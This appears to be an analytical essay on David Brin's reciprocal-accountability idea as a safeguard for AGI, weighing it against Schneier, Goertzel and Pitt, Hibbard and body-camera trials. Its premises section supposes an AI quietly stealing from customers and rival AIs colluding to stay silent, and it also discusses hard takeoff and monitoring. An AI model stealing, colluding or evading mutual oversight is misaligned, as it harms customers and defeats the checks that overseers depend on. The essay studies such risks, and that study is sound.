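# Reciprocal accountability as a safeguard for AI: David Brin's transparent-society argument applied to AGI builders and AI systems

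## The argument and the people who made it

Reciprocal accountability means that rivals expose and punish one another's errors and abuses. The term comes from David Brin, an American science fiction writer, who holds that nothing else has ever reliably restrained powerful people. He argued this at length in a 1998 book about surveillance and later applied the idea to the people, companies and governments that build very capable AIs. He also applied it to the AIs themselves, which would watch one another much as competing firms or scientists do. Several AI researchers independently arrived at similar proposals.

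David Brin has a doctorate in physics from the University of California at San Diego and has won Hugo and Nebula awards for his fiction. In *The Transparent Society*, Brin (1998) argued that cheap cameras and large databases would spread regardless of the law, and that the only open question was who would see what they recorded. If only the authorities had access, they would gain power over everyone else. He thought citizens could keep their freedom, and perhaps some privacy, if everyone had access and could watch the authorities too, an arrangement he called reciprocal transparency.

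Visibility does little unless somebody acts on it, and for that Brin relies on what he calls arenas, which are rule-bound contests such as markets, courts, elections and scientific disputes. An arena gives each contestant a motive to find the others' mistakes and a way to penalize them. Brin gives two examples in *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the opening chapter of the 1998 book. A scientific theory earns respect only by surviving critics who try to demolish it, and a company's share price falls when it blunders too often. These contests also need someone to keep them fair. In 2023 a reader of Brin's blog wrote that competition among AIs would require rules and referees, and Brin (2023) agreed in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*

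### Why some researchers doubted a guarantee

AI researchers came to the idea through a dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human mental work. The AI of the 2000s was narrow, so a program might schedule deliveries or trade currencies and do nothing else. No sharp line divides narrow AI from AGI. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, mention a workshop at which a dozen AGI experts tried to devise tests to tell them apart but reached no definite conclusion. Ben Goertzel was then chairman of an AGI company, Novamente, and he and Joel Pitt were working on OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build an AGI.

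People on every side of the dispute worried about an AGI that could rewrite itself. A program that understood its own source code could improve the methods behind its intelligence, which would make it better at improving itself further. If each round went quickly, the AI might go from about human level to far beyond it in days or even minutes. A rise too fast for others to respond to is called a hard takeoff. As Goertzel and Pitt point out, nobody had ever run such a process, and it might hit bottlenecks that nobody could yet see.

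Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for AI (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wanted to address the danger through the design of the AI itself. In 2001 he introduced the term Friendly AI for an AI designed to have goals that are good for humans and stay that way as it improves itself. According to Goertzel, people at the institute came to think that nobody should build an AGI without something close to a proof that it would be Friendly.

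Goertzel knew the institute well. It had helped pay for the start of OpenCog in 2008, and for a while he held the title of its director of research. In October 2010 he set out its reasoning in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) posted on its site. In his reconstruction, the institute argued that very few of all possible minds would care about humans, and that an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them because those values are complicated and fragile. It also argued that hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and that humans would have little hope of stopping one. It concluded that an AGI built without a proof of Friendliness would probably end the human race.

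Goertzel found the claim about possible minds reasonably plausible but had much less faith in the others. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. That would leave time to build early AGIs, study how they behave and use the results to develop a theory of their ethics. Much of the disagreement is about whether there would be time to correct a mistake, since a guarantee in advance looks indispensable unless other safeguards have a chance to work.

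The two camps had similar views of the stakes. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) started from a list of apparent agreements drawn up by Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director. The list included the views that AGI was likely this century, that it could threaten human existence, and that a good outcome would take careful effort.

Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that anyone could produce the proof, which would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would require stating "friendliness" as a formal goal, but moral philosophers had never managed to formalise human morality. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had raised this difficulty in 2006. A proof about behaviour in the physical world would also rest on a formal description of that world, and physicists do not have a complete one. Goertzel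 suspected that any AGI running on a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it used far too much computation to be built.

They saw little hope in a ban either. Countries that carried on would gain an advantage over those that stopped, a secret AGI project is much harder to detect than a nuclear test, and no government had a workable rule for telling harmless AI from the beginnings of the dangerous kind. They instead proposed nine measures to improve the odds. Some concern the design of the AGI's goals. Others call for it to improve itself slowly, in contact with many people, and to belong to a community of AGIs able to correct a member that goes wrong. The community proposal drew on Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who had argued in 2009 that a population of roughly equally powerful agents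 could reduce the risk from any one of them. They also leaned toward open development, but admitted that they could not show it to be safer.

Brin based his argument on human nature. In an August 2009 essay, which the IEET carried as *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, he wrote that all minds deceive themselves and that future AIs will presumably do so too. He argued that self-discipline cannot cure this and that only criticism from others helps. On this view, even an AI with carefully designed goals would need critics it could not silence. Brin, like Goertzel and Pitt, therefore looks for much of the safety outside the individual machine.

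Brin published *The Transparent Society* in May 1998 and extended reciprocal accountability to AIs in an essay in August 2009. J. Storrs Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, welcomed the essay and traced this way of thinking back to the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Goertzel and Pitt published their paper in February 2012 without citing Brin. In 2023 *Wired* ran Brin's article "Give Every AI a Soul—or Else", which proposed named AIs that earn rewards by reporting one another. Brin (2026) restated the idea in January in a contribution to the study *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*. His book on the subject, *AIlien Minds* (2026), followed in March; he published it himself so that he could keep revising it.

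### Six premises

In the January 2026 piece Brin describes competition between lawyers, businesses, philosophers and scientists as a method that humans could apply to synthetic beings, who might then hold each other accountable. How much has to be true for that to work is a longer story. Brin's post of 2023 lists three things that must be in place among AIs, and Goertzel and Pitt name others. Taken together, the writings rest on six premises:

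1. Powerful people behave better when others can see and punish what they do.
2. Outsiders and rivals can watch AGI builders in this way.
3. AIs would have a reason to take part in mutual accountability and to include humans in it.
4. No AI outgrows the rest.
5. Others can identify each AI, and reporting misconduct pays.
6. The watchers do not side with one another.

If all six hold, an AGI builder or an AI that does serious harm can expect others to expose and stop it. This gives humans some protection without a proof that any single AI is Friendly, but it only improves their odds. Goertzel and Pitt write that some risk remains whatever anyone does.

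The argument is an analogy that uses evidence from human societies to draw a conclusion about societies that contain AIs. It extends easily to the builders, since they are people and organisations of a kind that courts, journalists and competitors already deal with. Extending it to AIs is much harder, because an analogy supports its conclusion only so far as the features that make accountability work among humans are also present in the new case. Some of these features are so ordinary that people rarely mention them. A person has one body and usually one name. No individual is stronger than everyone else combined. People want money, reputation and liberty, which others can take away, and they don't by default share interests with the people they compete against. Software has none of these features by default, and its owners can copy it, merge it, rename it and run it on ten times the hardware.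 Premises 3 to 6 supply the missing features.

Premise 1 is the thesis of Brin's 1998 book, and the analogy to AI depends on it. If exposure did not improve the conduct of police chiefs and company directors, the analogy would give no reason to expect it to improve the conduct of AGI builders or AI systems.

Premise 2 is separate because a rule that holds for the powerful in general might fail for a group that works in secret or whose work outsiders cannot understand. The premises about AIs also depend on premise 2, because builders decide whether an AI has a lasting identity, what it is rewarded for and which other AIs it can talk to. An unwatched builder could therefore make premises 5 and 6 false before turning the AI on.

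To illustrate the remaining premises, suppose that several companies each run a powerful AI, and one of these AIs starts quietly stealing from its customers' accounts. A rival AI notices the odd payments. It will pursue the matter only if it benefits from a system in which AIs check one another, which is the first part of premise 3. The part about humans matters just as much, because AIs might punish every theft from a fellow AI but ignore the customers' losses.

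Even if the rival raises the alarm, this helps only if the other AIs, with whatever help humans can give, are able to stop the thief. The argument therefore needs premise 4, rough parity, which means that no AI is stronger than the others combined. A hard takeoff would end that parity. Goertzel and Pitt say that a society of AGIs offers no protection against a single member that rapidly outpaces the rest while its ethics change, though they hope the others might react in time.

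They would also have to know which AI to stop. An AI that exists as thousands of interchangeable copies, under whatever name its operator chooses, has no reputation to lose and can't be singled out for punishment. Brin therefore proposes individuation, in which each powerful AI would be a separate entity with a lasting name and location. Premise 5 also covers the informer's incentives. Watching takes effort and may provoke retaliation, so Brin wants AIs to be rewarded for exposing a rival's faults, for instance with more memory and processor space.

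The rival could still see the theft, say nothing and take a share. This is collusion, in which AIs that are supposed to check one another act together, or stay silent, against the interests of those they serve. An AI with a name, strength equal to its rival's and a reward on offer for reporting could still gain more by colluding with the thief, so the argument also needs premise 6. The premise requires different things in different versions of the argument. Brin expects AIs to expose one another because they compete, so his version fails if they stop competing. Goertzel and Pitt suppose a community whose members hold roughly similar ethics and correct anyone who departs from them. Their version would fail if everybody's ethics shifted in the same direction, because no member would then see anything to correct.

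## Brin's argument that the powerful behave better when everyone can watch them

*The Transparent Society* opens with two imaginary cities where tiny cameras sit on every lamp post and street crime has nearly vanished. In the first city the cameras send their pictures to police headquarters, and people on the street don't know who is watching them or why. In the second city anyone can use a wristwatch to see through any camera. A woman out late checks that nobody is waiting around the corner, and a parent finds out which way a child has wandered. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter is very careful to respect the teenager's rights because she knows strangers are watching her. The city bans cameras from some indoor places but not from police headquarters, where citizens can watch the officers who operate the system.

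Brin admits that both cities may strike readers as chilling, and that he would find it hard to get used to either. Because both use the same equipment, any difference between them must come from who can see the pictures. He thinks nearly everyone would choose the second city.

Brin spends much of the chapter arguing that people can't pick a third city without cameras, since the choice between the first two would mean little if they could. By 1998 Britain had over 300,000 surveillance cameras. King's Lynn, the town that started the trend with sixty, reported that crime near the cameras had fallen to a seventieth of its earlier level. Engineers could make a video camera smaller than a sugar cube, and one Californian firm was selling 500 to 1,000 disguised cameras a month, mostly to parents who wanted to check on babysitters.

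Brin argues that a law against surveillance would not help, because the people most able to break it are those the public has most reason to watch. The rich, the police and a technically skilled minority could still get cameras and would hide them better, while everyone else would lose the ability to watch them in return. He borrows the novelist Robert Heinlein's line that the chief effect of privacy laws is to make the bugs smaller. Residents of the first city may even believe an official announcement that the cameras are gone, when the authorities have only shrunk them.

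The forecast about cameras has held up, but the claim about law is harder to judge. Christine Peterson, executive director of the Foresight Institute, called the half of the book on surveillance brilliant. In her *Reason* magazine review, *Nowhere to Hide?*, she wrote that European database rules were so strict that people often ignored them entirely. Brin's argument depends on a more specific claim, that the powerful can ignore such rules while others can't. A law that officials sometimes break may still make spying rarer, for instance if courts refuse to hear illegally recorded evidence.

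### From being seen to behaving better

Suppose an official is tempted by a bribe. Exposure matters only if somebody detects the bribe, somebody denounces it publicly, and the official suffers as a result. An official who expects all three has a reason to refuse the money, and that reason weakens if any of them looks unlikely.

Brin relies on large numbers of people with different worries to detect threats. In *Disputation Arenas* (2000) he compares suspicious citizens to T-cells, immune cells that drift through the body looking for trouble. T-cells have no map of the body's ideal healthy state, but each kind is alert to something different, so when one misses a threat another may catch it. He thinks reporters, activists and opinionated amateurs do this job for a society more flexibly than any central authority could.

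Denunciation is harder, because leaders hate criticism and through most of history have been able to silence it. Brin does not think a good constitution is enough to stop them. He says that nearly every new Latin American nation of the early nineteenth century copied the checks and balances of the United States, and none stayed consistently free. He credits North America's better record to a habit of suspecting authority, which its stories and later its films kept alive. The comparison is loose, since the countries differed in many other ways. But by his own account, cameras are not enough, and people must also want to use them against the powerful.

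Even a slight penalty can deter people. Diners in a crowded restaurant mostly don't stare at one another, partly because someone who stares risks more embarrassment than the person being stared at. Brin asks what would happen if the law required paper screens between the tables. A peeper could then poke a hole and watch unnoticed, so the screens might lead to more staring.

Embarrassment will not restrain a police chief or a large company, so Brin needs the heavier penalties of his arenas. In his account, contestants first prepare in private, in laboratories, law offices, party meetings or companies, and then meet in the arena for a confrontation that one side can lose. He thought the internet of 2000 was very good for private preparation and very bad for confrontation, so groups hardened in their beliefs and bad arguments survived every refutation. In later remarks at the Potomac Institute,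 a policy research organisation, he counted sport as another arena.

The private phase is a large exception to openness. A law firm could not prepare a case if its opponents could read its files, so even the institutions Brin presents as models keep some secrets.

Brin's arenas also fail to punish some abuses that everyone knows about. In *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, Peter McCluskey writes that most of the corruption he is aware of involves things like campaign contributions that reward politicians for sugar import quotas. This corruption survives publicity because the people who lose by it don't lose enough to change their votes. Elections, one of Brin's arenas, therefore don't punish it even after it has been detected and denounced.

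### Surveillance, privacy law and sousveillance

Surveillance usually means the powerful watching people who can't watch them back, as when the police watch a street or a company watches its staff. Brin's first city works this way. Opening the control room to the public, rather than adding cameras, would turn it into the second city.

Privacy law tries to limit what anyone may collect or pass on. Brin groups its supporters with the programmers who promote encryption, since both want to let people conceal more, and calls their shared position "strong privacy". He says he likes privacy too, and homes in his second city are off limits. But he thinks people protect their privacy best when they can catch whoever invades it. On his transparency page he asks whether what a government knows about people matters more than what it might do to them, and he is mainly concerned with what it might do.

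Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer who builds wearable cameras, coined the word sousveillance for watching from below, as when a passer-by films an arrest. It replaces the French "sur" (above) in surveillance with "sous" (below). The watching still runs in one direction. Reciprocal transparency goes further by making the police and the passer-by equally visible to each other.

Brin has not always distinguished mutual watching from one-way watching. According to the Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, a summary of one of his seminars, he said that the key is to replace surveillance with sousveillance aimed at elites. Taken literally, that describes one-way watching. He also warned that even with elites under control, 51 percent of the people could vote, openly and honestly, to suppress the other 49. His remedy is a culture that dislikes nosiness more than anything else,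 so that people turn on busybodies and leave nonconformists alone. In a 1997 Metroactive article, Beth Givens of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had expressed unease about neighbours spying on one another. Brin's remedy is a weak answer to her concern because nobody knows how to create a social norm on purpose.

### Does the watching have to run both ways?

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, accepts that citizens should watch the powerful but denies that they gain anything by being equally visible themselves. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, Schneier (2008) argues that mutual disclosure preserves the balance of power between two people only if they start out equal. His example is a police officer who stops someone and demands identification. With the name, the officer can search police databases, create a record or put the person on a watch list. The person can ask to see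 the officer's identification, but can do very little with it.

He suggests treating the power people already have as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. He gives no numbers, but an invented example shows the effect. Suppose the citizen has an exponent of 1 and the officer an exponent of 2. If each learns 10 units of information about the other, the citizen gains 10 and the officer gains 100. If each learns 20 units, the citizen gains 20 and the officer gains 400, so the officer's gain rises from 10 times the citizen's to 20 times. On this model, the weaker party falls further behind as openness increases, even when both sides are equally open.

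Schneier still favours forced openness in government, such as cameras trained on the police and in the offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, because it narrows the gap in power between government and the public, whereas forced openness among ordinary people widens it. One of his cases is an example of sousveillance. In 2005 New York police arrested Erik Crespo, aged 17, over a shooting captured by a surveillance camera. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned him, and the defence then produced the recording. Prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges.

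The blog Boing Boing (2008) agreed with Schneier and added that the public has no way to be sure the powerful are disclosing everything. It mentioned a high-security system for filing tax returns online that Britain had reserved for the very rich, and that had only recently come to light.

In his reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin allows that power may multiply the value of information, but says it also multiplies the value of secrets, and that elites exploit their advantage best when nobody can see them. He sees unequal power as the problem that markets, science and democracy developed to solve. They solve it partly by setting elites against one another, such as unions against management, trial lawyers against corporations, and regulators against tycoons. Citizens can also pool their influence by joining campaigning organisations, which raises what he calls their "Schneier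 exponent". He adds that judges throw out the case every time police arrest someone for recording them, though he gives no count.

He also argues against the one-way alternative. Somebody would have to decide who counts as a dangerous elite, and he expects elites would control the definition. He asks for one historical example of elites who let themselves be blinded.

The reply's best point is about pooling. A motorist can do little with one officer's badge number, but a civil liberties group that has collected forty complaints about the same officer can do a good deal. But pooling takes time and works only for people whose complaint some organisation wants to take up, while the officer can use the motorist's name on the spot.

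Brin does much less to show that ordinary people must be visible too. Unions, regulators and campaigners need to see what powerful institutions do, but they can do that without seeing into anybody's private life. The Freedom of Information Act, open-meeting rules and the disclosure of lobbyists' expenses, which the book lists as successes, all put the duty to disclose on officials and organisations, so they support Schneier's rule at least as well as Brin's. The worry about who would draw the line is serious, but courts already draw such a line when they require a warrant for a wiretap, and Brin's reply does not discuss how well that works.

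Premise 1 still stands after this exchange, because Schneier agrees that exposure restrains the powerful. If he is right, the public should be able to watch AGI builders without the builders gaining an equal ability to watch the public.

Brin reasoned that big business and organised crime can also do harm in secret, so anyone who wants open government should want openness from everyone. He therefore opposed encryption for private citizens. His opening chapter quotes the economist Robin Hanson on the harm that unequal information does, from needless wars to failed negotiations. But in *Transparent Society*, a short message about a draft of the book, Hanson (1997) thought the weakest part of the analysis was the idea that everyone is as suspect as governments, because history provides much stronger reasons to worry about governments. If he is right, the case for watching a private AGI company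 needs evidence beyond the record of governments.

Brin expects that with enough openness everyone will turn out to have broken some law, and that this shared guilt will protect people from prosecution and eventually get bad laws reformed. Peterson found this plausible in the long run but objected that, in the meantime, the authorities enforce laws unevenly. A friend of hers, a homeowner with a family, owned a walking stick with a small sword inside and had no idea that possessing it was a felony in California. Full openness might expose him years before the legislature changed the law.

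### Whether seeing settles the matter

Other critics doubted what would happen once everyone could see. The rhetoric scholar Dale Carrico took up Brin's fable of a kingdom where only one person in a hundred can see, after eating a very bitter fruit. A rumour spreads that some of the sighted are lying to the rest. Some of the blind propose blinding everybody, but a little girl tells people to eat the fruit and look for themselves.

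Carrico (2005), in *Truths to Power*, objects that the fable treats sight as something people either have or lack, and assumes that everyone who has it sees the same world. Images need interpretation, and some people are better placed than others to see and to be believed. Brin had suggested that nobody would still be agonising over the Kennedy assassination if fifty cameras had been running instead of one. Carrico replies that if most of those cameras had belonged to people with a stake in one version of events, agreement among the recordings would not be reassuring. He adds that well-documented facts can also get lost among spam, scandal and the turnover of the news.

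Arenas partly answer this, since courts and scientific disputes exist because witnesses disagree. But a court settles a disagreement fairly only if both sides can afford to present their case, so Schneier's point about unequal power still applies.

Schneier (2023) himself later questioned whether contests are a good way to run a society. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, a talk to a security conference, he described democracy and markets as systems that use conflict to make decisions. Conflict is expensive. Americans spent $14.5 billion on the 2020 presidential and congressional elections, and companies worldwide spend $780 billion a year on advertising. People accepted such costs because central planning seemed worse, but he thinks coordination has become cheaper and conflict more costly. People in contests also learn to treat every gain by a rival as their own loss.

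These sums alone are a weak argument, because some of the spending informs voters and buyers, and Schneier does not estimate what the alternative would cost. Brin had also conceded in 2000 that arenas are inefficient, and claimed only that they are robust. Two other points in the talk are stronger objections. The rich find loopholes in the rules and then use their power to stop anyone closing them, which undermines the fair refereeing that arenas need. Such systems also react after harm is done, which was tolerable when one person could do only limited harm. Schneier names AI and synthetic biology among the technologies that remove this limit. A penalty after a catastrophe comes too late to protect its victims, although the prospect of punishment might still deter a builder who expects to survive the catastrophe.

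In the book's eighth chapter, Brin acknowledges that under some conditions transparency will not deliver accountability and secrecy may be the only hope for the "little guy".

### Police body cameras

Researchers can't easily randomise how open a whole society is, but they can randomise which police officers wear cameras. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, the protocol for a trial on railway-style ticket checks, describes two ways a camera might change an officer's behaviour. It might signal that misconduct is more likely to be caught, and it might make people more conscious of how they are acting. Brin's argument relies mostly on the risk of getting caught.

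The earliest randomised trial of police body cameras was probably the one in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people with 115 sworn officers. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (2015), randomly assigned 988 shifts over twelve months to be worked either with cameras that recorded all of the officers' contacts with the public or without cameras. The website Crime in America reports 17 uses of force on shifts without cameras and 8 on shifts with them. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, lists the difference in force as statistically significant and reports no significant difference in complaints.

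But the numbers are small. If cameras had no effect and each incident were equally likely to fall on either kind of shift, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. Officers could also work with a camera one day and without one the next, so better habits may have carried over and hidden part of the effect. On the other hand, William Farrar was the chief of the department he was studying, which gave his officers an unusually strong reason to take the cameras seriously. A department with a less interested chief might see less change.

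*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019) reports on a much larger trial, which covered 2,224 officers of the Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, DC. The cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on use of force, civilian complaints, other police activity and court outcomes. A trial of that size should have detected an effect close to the halving in Rialto.

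Results elsewhere also vary. The systematic review *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* counted at least 30 evaluations within six or seven years. In a randomised trial by Braga, Sousa and colleagues, officers with cameras drew fewer complaints and filed fewer reports of force than those without, but also made more arrests and issued more citations. This fits Schneier's objection rather well, since the cameras that restrained officers also seem to have given them more to use against the public. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras* rates an Australian programme as having negative effects on both force and complaints.

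The relevance of the body-camera trials to Brin's argument depends on who controlled the footage. The police departments in Rialto and Washington issued the cameras, and their officers wore them facing the public. Departments normally keep such recordings, and residents can see them only if the department releases them or a law or court requires it to. This is much closer to Brin's first city, where only the police can watch, than to his second, where everyone can.

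The trials also varied only whether an officer wore a camera, while Brin's claim is about who can watch. He could fairly say that the Washington result reflects cameras whose footage few outsiders ever see. But then he can't count Rialto as support, because an officer there may simply have been worried about what the chief would think. The Washington result does count against the looser idea that people behave better whenever a camera is running, though the trial didn't compare watched officers with unwatched ones, since any bystander with a phone could film an officer from either group.

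A trial that matched the two cities would put cameras on every officer and vary who had access to the recordings. Crespo's case is closer to this than either experiment, because the person being interrogated held the recording and his lawyers could take it to court. But it is a single case, and Schneier chose it because the recording worked. Recordings that a court ignored or nobody believed are much less likely to become examples.

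## Open AGI projects as protection against secret ones

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin goes through six technical routes to AGI, from programs based on formal logic to robots that grow up in human homes like children. He thinks secret projects are the most likely to end in a Hollywood-style disaster. His main example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares far faster than people can. He claims, without giving figures, that Wall Street firms have put more money into this branch of AI than all the top universities combined. The firms keep these programs secret, so they don't get the criticism and peer review that catch mistakes in science. Brin worries less about military AI because he thinks generals and admirals want to be able to switch it off.

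He approved of OpenAI, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman had recently set up with the aim of keeping AI research accountable by making it open. (OpenAI now sells access to its leading models and keeps the models themselves private.)

But an open project reveals only its own work. If OpenCog publishes all its code, a trading firm's secret program stays hidden. Anyone who recommends open projects as protection against secret ones has to explain how the open projects make secret builders less dangerous.

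### Goertzel and Pitt on open and closed development

Goertzel and Pitt had a stake in the question, since anyone could read, copy and change OpenCog's code. The closed alternative they considered was a top-secret installation staffed by people chosen for brilliance or good character. Their preference for openness was an intuition, and they gave several reasons for it.

They are sceptical of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even when the members are "genuine saints", and would rather draw on the intelligence of many people.

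They also expect many reviewers to find more faults than a few would. Linus's law, a saying among open-source programmers, is that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning a fault that baffles one reader will be obvious to another. A closed project rarely gets as much criticism, and outside theorists can't look for flaws in a design they have never seen. Finding faults matters for AGI because a good theory of friendly behaviour is no use if the program doesn't follow it.

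Linus's law works best for faults that show up when people use the software. A flaw in an AGI's goals might not show up until the AGI was powerful enough to act on them. Even a large number of readers could therefore miss it, though they would be more likely to find it than a few would.

Goertzel and Pitt argue that secrecy does not keep an AGI out of bad hands. Someone could subvert the group's leaders, outsiders could seize the project by force, or a member could defect for money, for power or after a quarrel. They see no reason to believe any group that thinks it is immune to these threats.

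However, terrorists or other malicious people could fork an open project, which means copying its code and developing it separately. Goertzel and Pitt partly answer this concern by pointing out that many terrorist groups exist and instructions for many dangerous technologies are already public, yet the groups make little use of them, apparently because most people who join can't turn published science into working machines. Goertzel and Pitt admit that nobody can say how strong this protection is. It would also be weaker for AGI than for other technologies, because a sufficiently capable AGI could do much of the engineering that a group's members can't.

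They conclude that neither approach is a panacea, and their reasons support this. Those reasons show that closed projects are less safe than they look, but not that open projects are safer than closed ones.

### Whether openness gives away the lead

The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* describes how a competitor can be dangerous through carelessness, without malice. In its example, Dr. Good wants to spend years testing her AI before she relies on it. Dr. Amoral skips the tests, so he will win any fair race. The hope was that the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving her an advantage. But if her team publishes its discoveries as it makes them, Dr. Amoral benefits from those researchers' work too.

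Suppose Dr. Good is eighteen months ahead of Dr. Amoral and needs twelve months for testing. If she keeps her work secret, she finishes with six months to spare. If publishing cuts her lead to three months, she must either release an AI with nine months of testing undone or let Dr. Amoral go first.

This argument assumes that secrecy would have preserved her lead. Goertzel (2016), in *Transparent AGI*, says that depends on what AGI turns out to be. If it is a fairly small and simple design that gives anyone who knows the trick a dramatic advantage, he accepts that there is a reasonable argument for keeping the trick secret, provided one trusts the people who know it. But he expects AGI to emerge from many different components over years of work, most of it in big companies. Their employees come and go, and they are not good at keeping secrets for long. He doubts that a government laboratory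 would do much better, because "there are plenty of spies and double agents about".

Leaks of this kind would reach rivals before they reached the public. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes a similar argument. Its writer used to think openness was bad for humanity because it would cause an intense race, and the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. The writer now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so announcing a milestone would not speed them up much. The Chinese Communist Party will probably find out what American laboratories are doing whether or not the American public does, so on this view secrecy mostly keeps information from the people who might object.

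If secrecy does gain a few months, though, Dr. Good still has a reason to want them. Dr. Good could keep some of that time by publishing selectively. Publishing a builder's goals, safety methods and test results would help outsiders judge it, but would give Dr. Amoral only a little help in building a rival. Publishing its source code would help him much more. Goertzel and Pitt ask whether there is a meaningful middle ground between fully open and fully closed development, and selective publishing seems the most promising option. It gives up some of the scrutiny they wanted, because outsiders could not check that the program matched its description.

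Goertzel has reasons for full openness besides leaks. He concedes that a malicious group would probably find it easier to get hold of an open AGI. But he suspects that closed development makes things more likely to go wrong when the people in charge mean well, or when they are a company or an army with narrow aims. Commercial goals, even harmless ones, lead developers to overlook some risks. The public would also be quicker to suspect a closed commercial AGI of manipulating people for the benefit of a few, and hackers might attack it. A closed military AGI could start an arms race.

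So the comparison depends on whether openness produces more robust and beneficial AGIs. Goertzel's evidence is the high quality of large open-source projects, especially Linux, an operating system that thousands of volunteers and companies have improved. He calls Linux an inexact analogy. It shows that open projects can produce excellent software and compete with rich companies, but an operating system has no goals of its own to worry about. He claims only that the supposedly decisive argument against openness (bad people will take the AGI and kill everyone) leaves out too much, not that he has a decisive argument for it.

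### Hibbard's case for watching the builders

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued for openness on grounds that hold even if open projects are no better or faster. His paper *Open Source AI* compares AI designers with elected officials and company directors. Voters and shareholders rely on these agents to do work they can't do themselves, and they insist on knowing what the agents decide because an agent may serve himself at their expense. The designers of superhuman AI will affect everyone's interests whether they like it or not, and they will be intensely tempted to serve themselves. Hibbard therefore wants law and public opinion to treat them as agents of humanity, which he thinks requires them to publish their designs.

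The last step is somewhat hasty, because the law could demand the equivalent of audited accounts from AI builders without demanding their source code, just as shareholders see a company's accounts but not every email. Hibbard returned to the point fifteen years later in *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), where he rejects a scheme in which third-party auditors would inspect AI systems and keep the details confidential. Regulators often end up serving the industry they regulate, and he thinks the stakes are too high to trust any small group. An auditor would have to analyse the same information anyway, and he expects public analysis to be more thorough.

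Hibbard's 2008 paper also connects openness to the dispute about whether safe AI can be guaranteed. Shane Legg had proved that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove that an AI would keep its friendly intentions. Hibbard answers that Legg's result rules out this proof too, because intentions have to exist in some physical machine. The next best thing, he argues, is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Openness would help even if Yudkowsky could get his proof, because mathematicians often make mistakes that others find by reading the published work.

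Hibbard rejects the comparison with nuclear or biological weapons that people who favour secrecy about AI tend to make. He accepts that secrecy about those weapons has arguably helped humanity, but he argues that an elite has reasons not to use them, because doing so would destroy productive capacity and its own legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would suffer neither loss and would become more powerful. It could also use its AI to stop anyone else from developing one, which is much harder to do with a bomb. I find this the strongest part of his paper, because it explains why keeping AI in a few hands might be dangerous even if nobody ever stole it.

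His answer to malicious builders is weaker. He says benign and competent people must build AI faster, and their AIs must then stop the harmful ones. He expected AI to progress gradually up to human level and to appear first in a democracy whose government commanded more technology than any other institution. The argument works only if both forecasts are correct. He also cites his experience with Vis5D, a system for displaying data in three dimensions that he made open source in 1989. None of his fears about releasing it came true, and its users were generous and helpful. He calls this anecdotal, and malicious people could do little harm with a program for displaying data.

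By 2016 Hibbard was relying more on public opinion. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) replies to the story of Dr. Good by asking how anyone knows that she is good. He wants people to be as angry about large secret AI projects as Volkswagen owners were about their cars, whose emissions software didn't do what the company claimed. Trade secrecy protected that lie. He hopes that such strong public feeling would lead the best developers to refuse to work in secret. This is the most direct answer to how openness could restrain a builder who rejects it, since a secret project that can't hire good developers is likely to fall behind, but it works only where developers care what the public thinks of them.

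Hibbard also expected there to be only a few human-level AIs at first, because they would need huge computing resources and would earn their owners the money to extend their lead. He therefore put his hopes in public oversight of the organisations that own them, rather than in a balance among many equal AIs.

### Whether anyone could find a secret project

Public anger can do little about a project that nobody knows exists, and Goertzel and Pitt were pessimistic about finding one. They imagine an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is close. After that, they argue, AGI would be too valuable for a ban to work, and "monitoring AGI development would be next to impossible". Even the controls on nuclear weapons, whose tests other countries can detect from a distance, have not entirely succeeded. Before the Sputnik moment,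 inspectors would have to notice a programmer at a hedge fund replacing approved statistical code with something cleverer.

They allow one exception, which is that governments might have time to negotiate treaties like those on nuclear weapons if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment. Otherwise they think a failed ban could be worse than none, because it would move the work from cooperating countries to "rogue nations" that cared less about ethics.

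In his 2016 reply, Hibbard argued instead that early human-level AI would be hard to hide, because it would need computing on a scale available to only a few institutions and would need to interact with the world to learn. He thought governments with strong public support could find secret projects and stop them, and that AI would help with the search.

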